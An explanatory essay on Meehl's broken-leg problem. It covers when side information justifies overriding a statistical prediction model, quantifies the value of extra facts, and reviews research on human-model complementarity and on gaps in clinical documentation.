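# The broken-leg case: when people know something a prediction model does not

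## Meehl's broken leg and the question it raises

Statistical prediction and clinical judgment are two ways of forecasting from the facts of a case. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines the facts. The rule may be an equation, a table of past rates or a trained machine-learning model, and anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. In clinical judgment, a person combines the facts in their head, sometimes after discussing them with colleagues. The word "clinical" comes from clinical psychology, but loan officers and admissions committees also use clinical judgment when they weigh a file.

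Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. According to Recht's *The Actuary's Final Word* (2025), the book grew out of lectures from 1947 on the boundary between idiographic inquiry, which tries to make sense of one individual, and nomothetic inquiry, which looks for laws that hold across a whole category. Meehl largely favored the formulas, which had done at least as well as the clinicians in the studies he could find. But he also described a case where following the formula would be absurd. The formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, but somebody has just heard that the professor broke his leg.

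### What goes into a formula and what stays outside

A formula can be very crude. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a study that the Illinois parole board published in 1928. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 offenders, including the nature of the crime, the offender's age and the number of previous offences. He counted how many of those facts experts considered favourable and used the count as his forecast. Three prison psychiatrists, who had the same facts available, used their own judgment to assess the men's prospects.

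Meehl distinguished the kind of data used in a prediction from the method of combining them. A psychologist who looks over a page of test scores and forms an opinion is using clinical judgment on numerical data. A formula can also use subjective impressions. In 1941 a researcher named Wittman built a scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy, and several of its 30 variables were psychiatrists' impressions, such as whether a patient's character was more "anal" than "oral". Once a psychiatrist has written such an impression down, a formula can use it like any other fact. Grove and Meehl would let a formula include a nurse's note that a patient seemed "withdrawn".

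So "the model cannot handle that sort of thing" is often untrue in principle, but in practice a finished model takes only certain inputs. A navigation app, for example, predicts how long a drive will take. Its features, the variables it takes as input, might include the distance to the destination. Inference time is when someone applies the finished model to a new case, such as when a driver types in an address months after the company trained the model on old journeys. Suppose the driver's sister has just phoned to say that a burst water main has closed the bridge ahead, and the closure has not reached the app. The closure is side information, a fact about this case that the person has and the model does not receive. If the app shows 20 minutes and the driver tells her client to expect her in an hour, she has made an override, a departure from the model's prediction in a particular case.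 Meehl's words for this are "countermand" and "countervail".

The driver need not be better than the app at estimating journey times, and on most mornings she would probably do worse. Her advantage this morning comes entirely from a phone call. People also override formulas when they have no extra information, because they weigh the same facts differently. To justify that kind of override, they have to claim that their judgment is better than the formula's.

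### The professor and the cinema

Meehl told the broken-leg story in a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night. For Professor X, it gives a probability of .90. Then the doctor reports that the professor has broken his leg, and no sensible sociologist would still believe the .90 figure.

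The equation did not account for broken legs because none of the 750 people in the sociologist's data had one. He had built it on 500 criterion cases, people whose cinema-going he already knew, and checked it on 250 cross-validation cases that he had set aside for a fair test. Even if he had thought to add a column for broken legs, it would have held 750 zeros, and no statistical method can estimate a weight from a column that doesn't vary. He made no mistake, and the equation may be excellent for the people it describes.

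Grove and Meehl argue that such facts matter despite being rare, for two reasons. A wrong guess matters for the particular patient, however unusual the reason for it. Also, many different facts, each rare, may together affect a sizable share of cases: one person has a broken leg, another has a visiting aunt, and a third has just lost his wallet. Grove and Meehl, who favor statistical prediction, concede that this is one of the few intellectually interesting worries its opponents have raised.

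The story changed slightly in later versions. In the 1996 version, the probability is .84, and Professor X is immobilised in a hip cast after fracturing his femur in an accident a few days earlier. Grove and Meehl attribute the example to the 1954 book, but the figure there is .90, as it is in the 1957 paper. The argument doesn't depend on the number. The hip cast makes the example slightly stronger, because someone determined to see a film might get to the cinema on crutches a few days after an ordinary broken leg, but a man in a hip cast almost certainly won't. The LitCharts study guide to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* summarises his later retelling by describing broken legs as rare and decisive. The fact is also certain, which matters because a rumour of a broken leg would be weaker evidence.

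### Why the sociologist may trust a fact he never tabulated

The sociologist's confidence is odd, because he trusts statistical tables and his tables include no cases of broken legs. What evidence does he have for rejecting a tested probability in favour of an untested factor?

Meehl answers that the broken leg belongs to a larger class, injuries and illnesses that immobilise people, and the sociologist, like everyone else, knows a great deal about that class. He has never observed how broken legs affect cinema attendance, but he has seen how such injuries affect walking to work, climbing stairs and going shopping, and going to the cinema also requires moving about. His evidence for overriding the prediction is as statistical in character as the evidence behind the equation, and there is far more of it, though nobody has written it down.

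The broken-leg case raises what statisticians call the reference class problem. One person belongs to many groups, and the rate of an event differs from group to group. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with Meehl's own chance of dying within the year. An actuary would start with the rate for white men of 75, raise it for his damaged heart valve, lower it because he is not overweight, walks five miles a day and has given up smoking, and then raise it again for some enlargement of the left ventricle. Each figure is a correct rate for its group. To choose among them, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group that still has enough cases for a stable rate. Grove and Meehl point out that this is not fully satisfactory, because stability is a matter of degree and there is no sample size at which it begins.

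Professor X is an extreme case of this difficulty. The sociologist's files contain no one from the narrowest group that fits him, academics who broke a leg this week. A forecast is still possible from a much wider group, immobilised people of every sort, because they behave so uniformly that the professor's age and profession make no difference. This method works only when the wider group is that uniform.

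Someone who cites a broken leg accepts that rates apply to individuals, and adds a specific fact that changes which rate applies. A more sweeping complaint is that statistics describe groups and therefore have nothing to offer on a unique individual. Grove and Meehl answer that complaint with a thought experiment. A dictator's prisoner must play Russian roulette once, and may choose between a revolver with one live round in six chambers and a revolver with five. The prisoner is a unique individual and will play only once, but he would be mad to think the choice didn't matter.

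### Four differences from an ordinary hunch

If overriding the formula is plainly right in the broken-leg case, why shouldn't clinicians do it often? A clinician who has interviewed a patient for an hour has dozens of facts that were not entered into any formula, and can claim that any of them justifies an override, just as the broken leg does. Meehl thought this comparison usually failed, and in the 1957 paper he gave four differences between the professor's broken leg and the facts clinicians tend to cite.

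A broken leg is an objective fact. Anyone who doubts it can look at the cast or ask for the X-ray, and two observers will rarely disagree. It also correlates almost perfectly with staying home, as people everywhere know from experience.

The broken-leg case also has no interactions to worry about, because a broken leg keeps shy and sociable people at home alike. An interaction occurs when the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, as when a drug helps young patients and harms old ones. When there are interactions, someone can know what a fact usually means and still be wrong about what it means for a particular person.

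The inference also doesn't depend on any doubtful theory. Knowing that people walk on their legs is enough to predict from the fracture that the person won't go to the cinema, so a behaviourist and a psychoanalyst would make the same prediction.

By 1996 Grove and Meehl had condensed the four into two near certainties, one about the fact and one about the link from the fact to the outcome. The shorter version is easier to remember, but the longer one is more useful for judging an actual case because it separates the ways the link can fail. The link may be weak on average, strong on average but absent in this patient, or claimed only in one school's textbooks.

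Meehl's contrasting case is a therapy patient called Jones. The formula gives Jones a score of .75, and the objection is that he supposedly has a problem with mother-figures. This objection does badly on all four points, though a case conference might take it seriously. A clinician has to infer the problem from what Jones says and does, with no equivalent of an X-ray to confirm it, and another clinician may infer something else. Probably nobody at the conference knows how often people with such a problem turn out differently from other patients. The problem's effect could easily depend on other things, such as who the therapist is. The objection also assumes a theory about how feelings towards a parent carry over into adult relationships, and psychologists of different schools dispute that theory.

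Some invented numbers show how quickly these doubts eat up the force of the objection. Read the .75 as the probability of the outcome that the formula forecasts. Suppose the clinician has a 60 per cent chance of being right that Jones has the problem, and suppose that the outcome comes about for only half of the patients who really have it. If Jones does not have it, leave his figure at .75. The revised probability is then

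0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.60.

The clinician's insight has moved the figure, and if it is sound it was worth having, but the outcome is still more likely than not and the forecast stands. To bring the figure below one half at that level of confidence, the problem would have to cut the outcome to fewer than one patient in three, which is a very strong effect for a trait of this kind. Now do the same for the professor. Let the doctor's report be right 99 times in 100, and let one immobilised man in a hundred get himself to the cinema anyway:

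0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 0.02.

The doctor's report lowers the probability from .90 to about .02. Both calculations have the same form, but the report reverses the forecast because both of its links are close to certain, whereas the remark about mother-figures relies on two uncertain ones.

One can object that Meehl biased the comparison by choosing a fracture as one example and a piece of psychoanalytic speculation as the other. Much of what people know about a case falls between these extremes. A loan officer may know that an applicant's largest customer has just gone bankrupt. Anyone can check this, and it needs little theory, but its effect on repayment varies widely because some firms would find another customer within a month. The four differences help identify the weakest part of the reasoning in such cases, though they don't divide the cases into two groups.

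### Why "we use both" is no answer

Many practitioners say they don't have to choose between the formula and the clinician, because they use both and the two complement each other. Grove and Meehl grant that this is true of research. Between decisions, there is time for psychologists to get ideas from both statistics and patients, for a committee to learn from past figures, and for someone to improve a formula by adding a fact that clinicians have used successfully.

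A decision, however, cannot follow two conflicting predictions. Suppose an equation predicts that an applicant to dental school will do well, and the dean's committee, looking at the same file, predicts that he will do badly. The school cannot both admit him and reject him. A parole board is in the same position. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) explain in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that in Pennsylvania, offenders with maximum sentences of two years or more come up for parole after serving half of the maximum, and the board then grants or withholds it. If the formula and the board agree, it makes no difference which one is followed. If they disagree, the decision follows one of them, and describing the procedure as "using both" hides which one it was.

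Grove and Meehl quote a joke by the statistician Maurice Kendall on this point. If some people said the earth rotates from east to west and others said it rotates from west to east, a few well-meaning citizens would suggest that it does a little of each, or perhaps does not rotate at all.

The joke is slightly unfair, because when the forecast is a number, one can average the formula's figure with the clinician's. But a fixed rule for combining them, such as always taking the midpoint, is itself a statistical prediction that uses the clinician's opinion as an input. If someone instead decides case by case how much weight to give the formula, the final step is clinical judgment. Either way, one still has to choose which method to trust, now for combining the two figures. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an appraisal of Meehl's work, counts it among his main contributions that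 he convinced people the problem was real, despite many objections.

Life insurers have long had a settled practice for this. The company's examining physician reports the facts about an applicant and makes a recommendation. Grove and Meehl note that if the recommendation goes against a strong actuarial finding, the company follows the actuarial finding. The company still uses the physician's observations, combining them with the other facts in an actuarial table.

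Meehl did not go quite that far. He observed that people will use their heads for most decisions because no formula exists. His question concerns cases where a formula does exist and its prediction differs from the judgment of the person in charge. He proposed that researchers monitor how confident clinicians are in these cases, but a practitioner with a patient waiting cannot wait for the results. For that practitioner, the 1957 paper ends with the rule that one should use one's head against the formula if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

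## How much a fact the model lacks can add

Meehl's rule covers when a practitioner should override a formula, but not how much forecasts would improve if everyone followed it. That depends partly on how much information people have that their formulas do not use.

### The person's facts and the model's facts

Dawes and colleagues distinguished four ways the clinician's information can relate to the formula's, using a scheme the mathematician Gergonne published in 1817.

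The person and the model may have the same facts. In a 1976 study by Libby, loan officers looked at financial information on 60 firms and predicted which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74 per cent of the time, and a statistical method was right 82 per cent. Meehl's rules for a fair comparison require both sides to have the same facts, because any difference in accuracy then comes from how each side combines them.

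A person may have all the information a model uses, and more. In the Pennsylvania parole hearings, the interviewers had each prisoner's record and also met the prisoner, while a formula used only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules. The interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to how the parolees fared over the following year (the largest correlation was .06). The formula did a little better, at .22. In Professor X's case, the sociologist likewise has the equation's inputs as well as the doctor's report. Dawes and colleagues found no study in which the formula used all the clinician's information and more.

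The person's facts and the model's may overlap, with each having some that the other lacks. Dawes and colleagues call this relation "disjunctive", which is a confusing name for sets that share some facts. Their example is a 1988 study by Goldman and others, in which doctors and a computer model judged whether patients' chest pain came from a heart attack. The driver who hears by phone about the burst water main is in the same position. She and the app both have the destination, but she doesn't have the app's record of old journey times, and the app doesn't have the news about the water main.

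The person and the formula may also have no facts in common. Researchers have rarely compared them under this condition, but an example would be a doctor who examines a patient without seeing any laboratory results and a formula that uses only those results.

A comparison between a person and a model is harder to interpret when they have different facts. In a 1989 hospital study, a critical care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than APACHE-II, a scoring system based on acute physiology and chronic health. The doctor had also taken a history and examined the patient. He may have combined the facts better than the score did, or he may have noticed something at the bedside that would have improved the score if it had been included. Dawes and colleagues favour the second explanation, and note that a later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to hospital discharge better than such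 doctors did. Because of this ambiguity, Dawes and colleagues advise researchers to give the person and the model the same facts wherever possible. The ambiguity does not arise when a model predicts better from fewer facts, because extra information cannot explain its advantage.

In *Judgmental versus statistical prediction*, Yaniv and Hogarth (1993) proposed that the relative accuracy of people and models depends on how much contextual information there is and whether both have it. This is compatible with the advice to give people and models the same information, because the two papers concern different questions. Equalising the information helps to test which method combines facts better, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on its doctors or a model should keep the difference, since its doctors will go on examining patients. The proposal does not include an estimate of how much a given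 piece of context adds to accuracy.

### The value of an extra fact

Some notation makes the question exact. Let X stand for the features that the model takes, U for the side information, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. E[Y|X] is the average outcome among all cases with the same X, which for a yes-or-no event is simply its probability. Score each forecast by its squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The best possible forecast from the features alone is then E[Y|X], and the best possible forecast from features and side information together is E[Y|X,U]. By a standard result in probability theory, moving from the first to the second lowers the mean squared error by

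E[ Var( E[Y|X,U] | X ) ].

Cases that look the same to the model form a group and get the same forecast. Someone who also has the side information would give some of them a higher forecast and others a lower one. The variance measures how far these new forecasts spread around the old one, and the outer E averages that spread over all the groups.

The result holds because the error of the model's forecast has two parts: the error that would remain even with the side information, and the amount the forecast would change with that information. Learning the fact removes the second part. The remaining error averages zero however the forecast changes, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their mean squares add up.

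A fact therefore adds nothing if it does not change the forecast. Even a fact closely related to the outcome can add nothing, because the model's features may already imply it. For example, a clinician who discovers that a patient is retired has learned very little if the formula already includes the patient's age, which is 80.

Knowing a real fact that a formula lacks can also make no difference to a decision. Dawes once introduced a cut-off on grades and test scores for graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. To test it, he secretly passed his colleagues any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have a particular strength that grades and scores didn't capture. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, there was one above it with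 a comparable strength.

The gain also cannot be negative when the fact is used in the best possible way. A person who gives the fact too much weight can easily do worse than the formula alone.

The amount that extra facts can add also has an upper limit, because they can only remove error that the model has left. When a forecast of .90 is correct for its group, the mean squared error is .90 × .10 = .09, so no set of facts can reduce it by more than .09. For a forecast of .99, the limit is about .01. Nobody could remove some of this error when the forecast is made. Dawes and colleagues give the example of old friends whom a parolee happens to meet in his first few days out of prison. These meetings may greatly affect what he does next, but nobody can know about them at the time of the hearing.

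### A thousand people with a score of .90

Suppose the cinema equation gives each of 1,000 people a .90 probability of going, and is right about them as a group, so 900 go and 100 stay at home. Ten of those 100 are immobilised, like Professor X. The other 90 stay at home for reasons that nobody knows.

Anyone who follows the equation will predict that all 1,000 people go, and will make 100 errors. Someone who also knows that ten of them are immobilised will predict that those ten stay at home, and will make 90 errors.

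The squared error falls by a similar proportion. With the equation alone it is .0900. The person with side information gives the ten a forecast of 0, which is exactly right. The remaining 990 people include the 900 who go, so their forecast rises slightly, from .90 to 900/990, or about .909. The mean squared error over all 1,000 is now

0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (0.909 × 0.091) ≈ .0818.

The formula for the value of side information gives the same difference. The prediction falls from .90 to 0 for 1 per cent of the group and rises by less than .01 for the other 99 per cent, so the average squared change is .0082.

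Knowing about the injury cuts the squared error for Professor X from .81 to zero. Averaged over everyone with the same score, the improvement is a hundred times smaller, because only one person in 100 has such an injury. A fact can therefore be decisive for one person but improve accuracy only slightly on average. Someone who remembers a brilliant override and someone who finds that overrides hardly changed the year's figures may both be right.

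A less striking fact could add as much. Suppose the sociologist learned which of the 1,000 people live near a cinema. Half of them do, and they go with probability .99, while the other half go with probability .81. Every forecast moves by .09, so the average squared movement is .0081, almost the same as for the broken legs. Yet no yes-or-no prediction changes, since .81 still means the person will probably go, and the number of errors stays at 100. Which fact is more useful depends on the use of the forecast. Knowing who lives near a cinema would help in deciding how many seats to put out in each district, but a friend deciding whether to wait for the professor in the foyer needs to know about the leg.

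The example also shows how much Grove and Meehl's point about the combined effect of many rare facts could matter. If there were ten kinds of exception, each keeping ten different people at home, someone who knew about all of them would make no errors. If injuries are the only exception anyone hears about, knowing about them prevents only ten of the hundred errors. Researchers have to use records of real decisions to estimate which case is closer to the truth.

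### What a person and a model could achieve together

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, start with the errors that a person and a model each make alone and ask how many the two could avoid by working together. They use the term "complementary team performance" only when the joint decisions have a lower average error than either the person or the model alone.

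Their measure of the room for improvement is complementarity potential. Let L_H be the person's average loss and L_AI the model's, where "loss" can be any measure of error. The potential is the average loss of whichever of the two is better on their own:

CP = min(L_H, L_AI).

Their illustration has 25 decisions, and the loss is the number of wrong answers. The model gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, including five that both get wrong. The model makes fewer errors, so the potential is its loss, 13.

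Hemmer and colleagues then divide this potential into two parts. The inherent potential comes from the eight of the model's 13 errors on which the person had the right answer, which the team could correct by taking that answer. The collaborative potential comes from the other five, on which neither was right, so the team could correct them only by working out a new answer. For any measure of loss, when the model is better overall, the inherent part is the average over all cases of max(0, l_AI − l_H), and the collaborative part is the average of min(l_H, l_AI), where l_H and l_AI are the person's and the model's losses on a single case.

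Two wrong answers can combine to produce a right one. Hemmer and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour while the model finds no cancer. If the radiologist sees which region of the scan the model relied on and considers it together with the patient's history, they may reach the correct diagnosis of a benign tumour. This happens more easily with numerical forecasts. If the driver's estimate is ten minutes too long and the app's is ten minutes too short, the average is exactly right.

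The complementarity effect is the team's actual gain, calculated as the better party's loss minus the team's. In the example, the team gets nine decisions wrong, so the effect is 4, or 31 per cent of the potential.

| | Inherent | Collaborative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Realised effect | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The collaborative effect of 1 is the net result of three gains and two losses. The team found the right answer to three of the five decisions that the person and the model had both got wrong, but it also rejected two answers that the model had got right. The division into two parts is useful because a team's overall score would not show this.

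The potential is less useful for estimating how much side information can add, because it compares the better party with someone who is never wrong. In the cinema example, if the person alone does no better than the formula, the potential is the formula's squared error, .09. Knowing about the broken legs reduces that error by .0082, and much of the remaining error may be due to luck.

The inherent part has a similar weakness, because calculating it requires knowing the outcomes. If two people guess the results of coin tosses, each will be wrong half the time, and on a quarter of the tosses the first will be wrong and the second right. By the definition, their inherent potential is a quarter of all tosses, although neither knows anything about how the coin will land and no team could use that potential. To realise inherent potential, somebody must know beforehand whose answer to take. A broken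 leg is valuable partly because it gives the person a clear reason to take their own answer over the model's.

### Better informed or better at using information

Hemmer and colleagues trace differences between the person's decisions and the model's to two sources. Information asymmetry means the person and the model have different facts about the case. A model that reads X-rays has only the pixels, while the radiologist can talk to the patient and look at the medical records. The model can also have facts the person lacks, as when a driving assistance system uses laser sensors whose readings the driver does not have. Capability asymmetry means the person and the model use the same facts differently. People can learn a task from a few examples and reason about causes, while models can detect small variations in large amounts of data. Hemmer and colleagues tested the first source in an experiment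 on house prices and the second in one on classifying images.

An earlier version of *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) uses Meehl's broken leg as an example of information asymmetry at inference time. Even if the person and the model had learned the same things from past cases, their predictions about the professor would still differ, because only the person has heard from the doctor that the professor's leg is broken.

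People can easily mistake extra information for better judgment. Dawes and colleagues quote a 1990 paper on business forecasting by Blattberg and Hoch, who called the experts' inside information "intuition". These experts had more information than the models did, but the word suggests a talent for seeing what the numbers mean. If a manager's forecasts are better because a customer has told her about a large order, the company can ask her to enter such orders in the system. She would have no new fact to enter if she were only reading the same sales figures more shrewdly.

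Having more information also does not guarantee better forecasts. The parole interviewers had everything the formula used, but their ratings were still worse. If they had used all their information perfectly, they would have done at least as well as the formula, and nobody would have needed it. The usual argument for pairing a person with a model therefore depends on both the person having a fact the model lacks and the model being better at combining the rest.

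### Sharing some facts and not others

A simulation can separate the effect of information from that of skill by giving both forecasters the same skill. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, built one in which a program stood in for the human. Each simulated case had ten features, all independent random numbers with an average of zero and a variance of 1. The outcome was their sum plus a random disturbance, also with a variance of 1. The "human" and the "model" each learned a linear regression from 8,000 cases and then forecast the outcomes of 2,000 new ones. Both had some of the features, and each had half of the rest.

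In this artificial world, each feature a forecaster lacks adds 1 to the mean squared error, and the disturbance adds another 1 that nobody can remove. The table is calculated from this set-up, assuming that both forecasters have learned the right weights.

| Features both have | Features each has alone | Error of either one | Error of their plain average | Error with all ten features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
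| 0 | 5 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The fewer features the two forecasters share, the more they can gain from each other. But a plain average of their forecasts captures only half of the possible gain, because a feature that only one of them has enters the average at half its proper weight. Someone with all ten features would forecast better than someone who could only average the two forecasts. Sharing a fact can therefore be more useful than sharing only the conclusion drawn from it.

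Rastogi and colleagues let the weights differ from case to case, instead of using a plain average, and calculated the best ones on the test cases. The joint forecast beat both forecasters. It tended to mix both opinions in each case when the forecasters had few features in common. When they shared most features, it tended to lean more towards one forecaster in some cases and the other in the rest. Rastogi and colleagues call the joint forecast idealised and expect real people to fall short of it. A person who has to choose the weights before the outcome is known cannot tell so exactly which forecaster to trust.

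In a second simulation, the human had nine features and the model had only the tenth, which was visible in some cases and replaced by a zero in others. The joint error fell as the tenth feature became visible more often. According to the formula for the value of side information, a feature visible in a fraction α of cases has a value of α. A fact available in one case in ten therefore has a tenth of the value of the same fact available in every case.

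Each of these features shifts the outcome by a moderate amount, and none can override the other nine the way a broken leg would. The simulations are more relevant to a loan officer who knows several ordinary things about an applicant than to a sociologist who has heard from the doctor about a broken leg.

### A few well-chosen facts against a long fixed list

So far, the facts available to the person have been fixed in advance. But a doctor can ask one patient about sleep and another about money, depending on how the conversation goes, while a conventional model takes the same inputs for everybody. In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) open with the surgeon Atul Gawande's retelling of the broken-leg story and ask whether the freedom to choose questions makes up for having fewer facts.

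In Iakovlev and Liang's theory, a large number of yes-or-no facts describe each person. A few are standard, such as symptoms and test results, and both the human evaluator and the model have those. The model also uses a large, fixed share of the non-standard facts. The human evaluator learns a smaller share, chosen to suit the person in front of her. Iakovlev and Liang generously assume that their conversation brings out whichever facts help that person most, without describing the conversation itself. They define the value of context as the improvement these facts bring over an evaluation that uses the standard facts alone.

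Two assumptions matter most. First, the person under evaluation has no idea beforehand how any of the non-standard facts bears on the outcome, so these facts all look alike. Second, the outcome is equally hard to predict however many facts there are, so a longer list describes people in finer detail but contains no more information in total.

Iakovlev and Liang prove that, under these assumptions, the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of facts grows. More facts mean more combinations to choose from, and so a better chance that one of them would change the evaluation. But each combination also leaves more facts unknown, and this second effect eventually outweighs the first. If there are two facts in all and the evaluator learns one, only two complete descriptions of the person remain possible, and her evaluation is the average of the two corresponding outcomes. If there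 are 20 facts and she learns ten, 1,024 descriptions remain, and an average over so many hardly differs from the average she started with.

People who want an accurate evaluation, as patients usually do, should therefore prefer the model once there are enough facts. If the human learns 10 per cent of the facts and the model uses 90 per cent, 14 facts are enough under mild conditions on what the person wants. The human then learns one fact, chosen for the individual, and the model uses 12 fixed ones.

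In the theory, some people are better off with the human evaluator, but not because she is more accurate. One example is a worker who dislikes risk and whose wage will equal the evaluation. An evaluator who knows less gives evaluations that stay closer to the average, so the worker's wage is less risky.

In the cinema example, the average gain was small but the gain for Professor X was very large. Iakovlev and Liang's theorem shows that, under their assumptions, even the largest gain that anyone in the population can expect shrinks to zero. Those assumptions rule out a case like Professor X's. His case is possible because it violates the first assumption, since everyone knows beforehand how a broken leg affects a trip to the cinema.

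Iakovlev and Liang discuss this kind of exception, using the example of a patient with a possible thyroid condition who lived near Chernobyl at the time of the 1986 nuclear disaster. He knows that this raises his risk, and telling the doctor can change the evaluation a good deal, however many other facts there are. The theorem can also fail when only a few facts matter and one conversation can cover them all. Whether a conversation can do so may change as knowledge advances. A model may diagnose a disease accurately from features of a scan that nobody can put into words, and a patient then has little to gain from a conversation. If researchers later identify and name those features, a short description might be enough.

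The theory also leaves out facts that only the human evaluator can obtain, such as the doctor's report about Professor X. The theorem therefore doesn't count against broken-leg overrides, though it does count against the vaguer hope that listening to a person for long enough will always turn up something unusual that would change the forecast.

The same reasoning applies to large language models. Iakovlev and Liang point out that these could also ask each patient different questions, but conclude that someone who cares about accuracy should still prefer a conventional model with many inputs to a chat with ChatGPT that brings out only a few facts. The patient from Chernobyl should mention where he lived, but the theorem applies to all other facts about him whose effects he does not know, so he can expect little benefit from adding them.

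## Why the decisive fact is missing from the data

The sociologist's files contained nothing about broken legs because broken legs are rare, so a bigger sample might have helped. Road closures are common, but the driver's app had no record of the one on her route that morning. A bigger sample would not have helped her, because someone had to report that closure to the app. Whether more data or a newer kind of model would help therefore depends on why the fact is missing.

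### Rare facts

Finding nobody with a broken leg among 750 people does not show that such injuries are extremely rare. If 0.4 per cent of the population had one, a random sample of 750 would still include none about one time in 20, since 0.996^750 ≈ 0.05. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the sociologist's data are compatible with any frequency up to about 0.4 per cent, or up to about 200 people in a town of 50,000.

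Suppose 0.2 per cent of people have a broken leg. The sociologist would then need 15,000 records to expect 30 people with broken legs. Even if all 30 stayed at home, the same reasoning would only show that fewer than about 10 per cent of people with broken legs go to the cinema. He can get a much lower figure from common knowledge about broken legs.

Grove and Meehl conceded that many different rare facts could add up. If 100 different facts each occur in 0.2 per cent of people, independently of one another, the share of people with at least one is

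1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 0.18.

About 18 per cent of people would have something unusual about them that might matter. Most unusual facts are far less decisive than a broken leg, so they don't necessarily make the forecast wrong.

The 15,000 records would contain about 30 instances of each of the 100 facts, so in principle the sociologist could add 100 columns to his table, but he would have to think of all 100 facts beforehand. Even if none of them made a difference, about five would appear to when tested at the usual 5 per cent level. Combinations are even harder to test, because any two of these facts occur together in only one person in 250,000. He would need 7.5 million records to expect 30 instances of a pair.

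Rare cases are just as scarce in real records. For *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues asked nurses in four units of an American teaching hospital to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4. They collected ratings for 31,159 patient-shifts, each covering one patient during one nursing shift. Nurses gave the highest rating at the start of a shift only 12 times. At that rate, about three in four files of 750 patient-shifts would contain no such case.

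### Facts that nobody writes down

Many facts are common enough to count but are never recorded. Meehl warned that a patient may have had a sign that the clinic file does not mention. The clinician may not have looked for it, or may have noticed it and not written it down.

*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) examined how much clinicians' notes leave out, using video recordings of 49 visits to 11 clinicians at clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Two reviewers compared the transcript of each visit with the clinician's note. Only 15 of the 49 notes adequately covered the biomedical issues that patients had brought up. The notes covered psychosocial issues, such as trouble affording food, in 45 visits when the clinician had raised them, but in only 22 when the patient had.

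This pattern suggests that broken-leg facts will be hard to find in medical notes. Clinicians mostly ask about things they expect to matter, and an unusual fact is more likely to come up because the patient mentions it. Weiner and colleagues could not tell why clinicians left these issues out. The clinicians may have forgotten, or decided that something else was more urgent, and some omissions were probably harmless. The sample was also small, and everyone in it knew about the camera.

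An earlier study that Weiner and colleagues cite avoided that last problem. Actors posing as patients visited 36 physicians and secretly recorded the conversations. In 105 visits, the researchers counted 455 findings that the physicians had failed to document, more than four per visit, and 181 that they had documented falsely.

An invented example shows what such omissions do to a formula. Of 1,000 patients leaving hospital, 100 live alone, and staff write this down for only 50 of them. Suppose 40 per cent of people who live alone return to hospital within a month, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. The formula will correctly give the 50 recorded patients a risk of 40 per cent. The other 950 include 50 who live alone without anyone having noted it, and their overall rate is

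(900 × 0.20 + 50 × 0.40) / 950 ≈ 0.21.

The 21 per cent figure is right for the 950 as a group, so checking the formula's accuracy would reveal no error. But 50 of them have nearly twice that risk, and a nurse who knows that one of them lives alone has good reason to depart from the formula.

Some scoring rules treat a missing reading as normal. The modified early warning score (MEWS) adds up points for abnormal blood pressure, heart rate, breathing, temperature and consciousness. In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) calculated MEWS from hospital data and gave missing readings zero points, because nurses who work out the score by hand often do the same.

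Notes can also record things that did not happen. Nearly half of the notes that Weiner and colleagues examined referred to information or observations that reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not. Weiner and colleagues suspect templates, which insert ready-made text, such as standard physical examination findings, that the clinician is supposed to check. A model that uses notes as input may therefore be given a normal result for an examination that nobody carried out.

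### What a recording adds

Grove and Meehl suggested taping team meetings and case conferences to collect the unrecorded facts that clinicians cite when they argue for a decision. They said this would not require a research grant. They also mentioned a computer that would analyse a patient's talk from moment to moment and signal to the therapist. They called this a science fiction idea but thought it would be foolish to dismiss it.

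Ambient scribes come close to this and are now in everyday use. An ambient scribe is software that transcribes a consultation and uses a large language model to draft the doctor's note. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto who had used one. Before the interviews, they watched five of the doctors at work and had the other 12 demonstrate how they used the software. The fieldwork took place in late 2024, so the products have probably improved since.

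A software scribe partly solves the problem that Weiner and colleagues found, because it can pick up an issue no matter who raises it. Eleven of the 17 doctors said the scribe let patients talk more freely, because it could sort a rambling conversation into separate problems.

But 14 of the 17 said it left out things that were understood but not said. A patient points and says it hurts "here", and the microphone does not pick up where. Some doctors have learned to say the location aloud, as in "your medial left knee", which patients find odd. Doctors also keep some thoughts to themselves. One told a patient that she had a lump that needed investigation, and only afterwards wrote that it was large, fixed to the chest and concerning, so the recording did not show how worried the doctor was.

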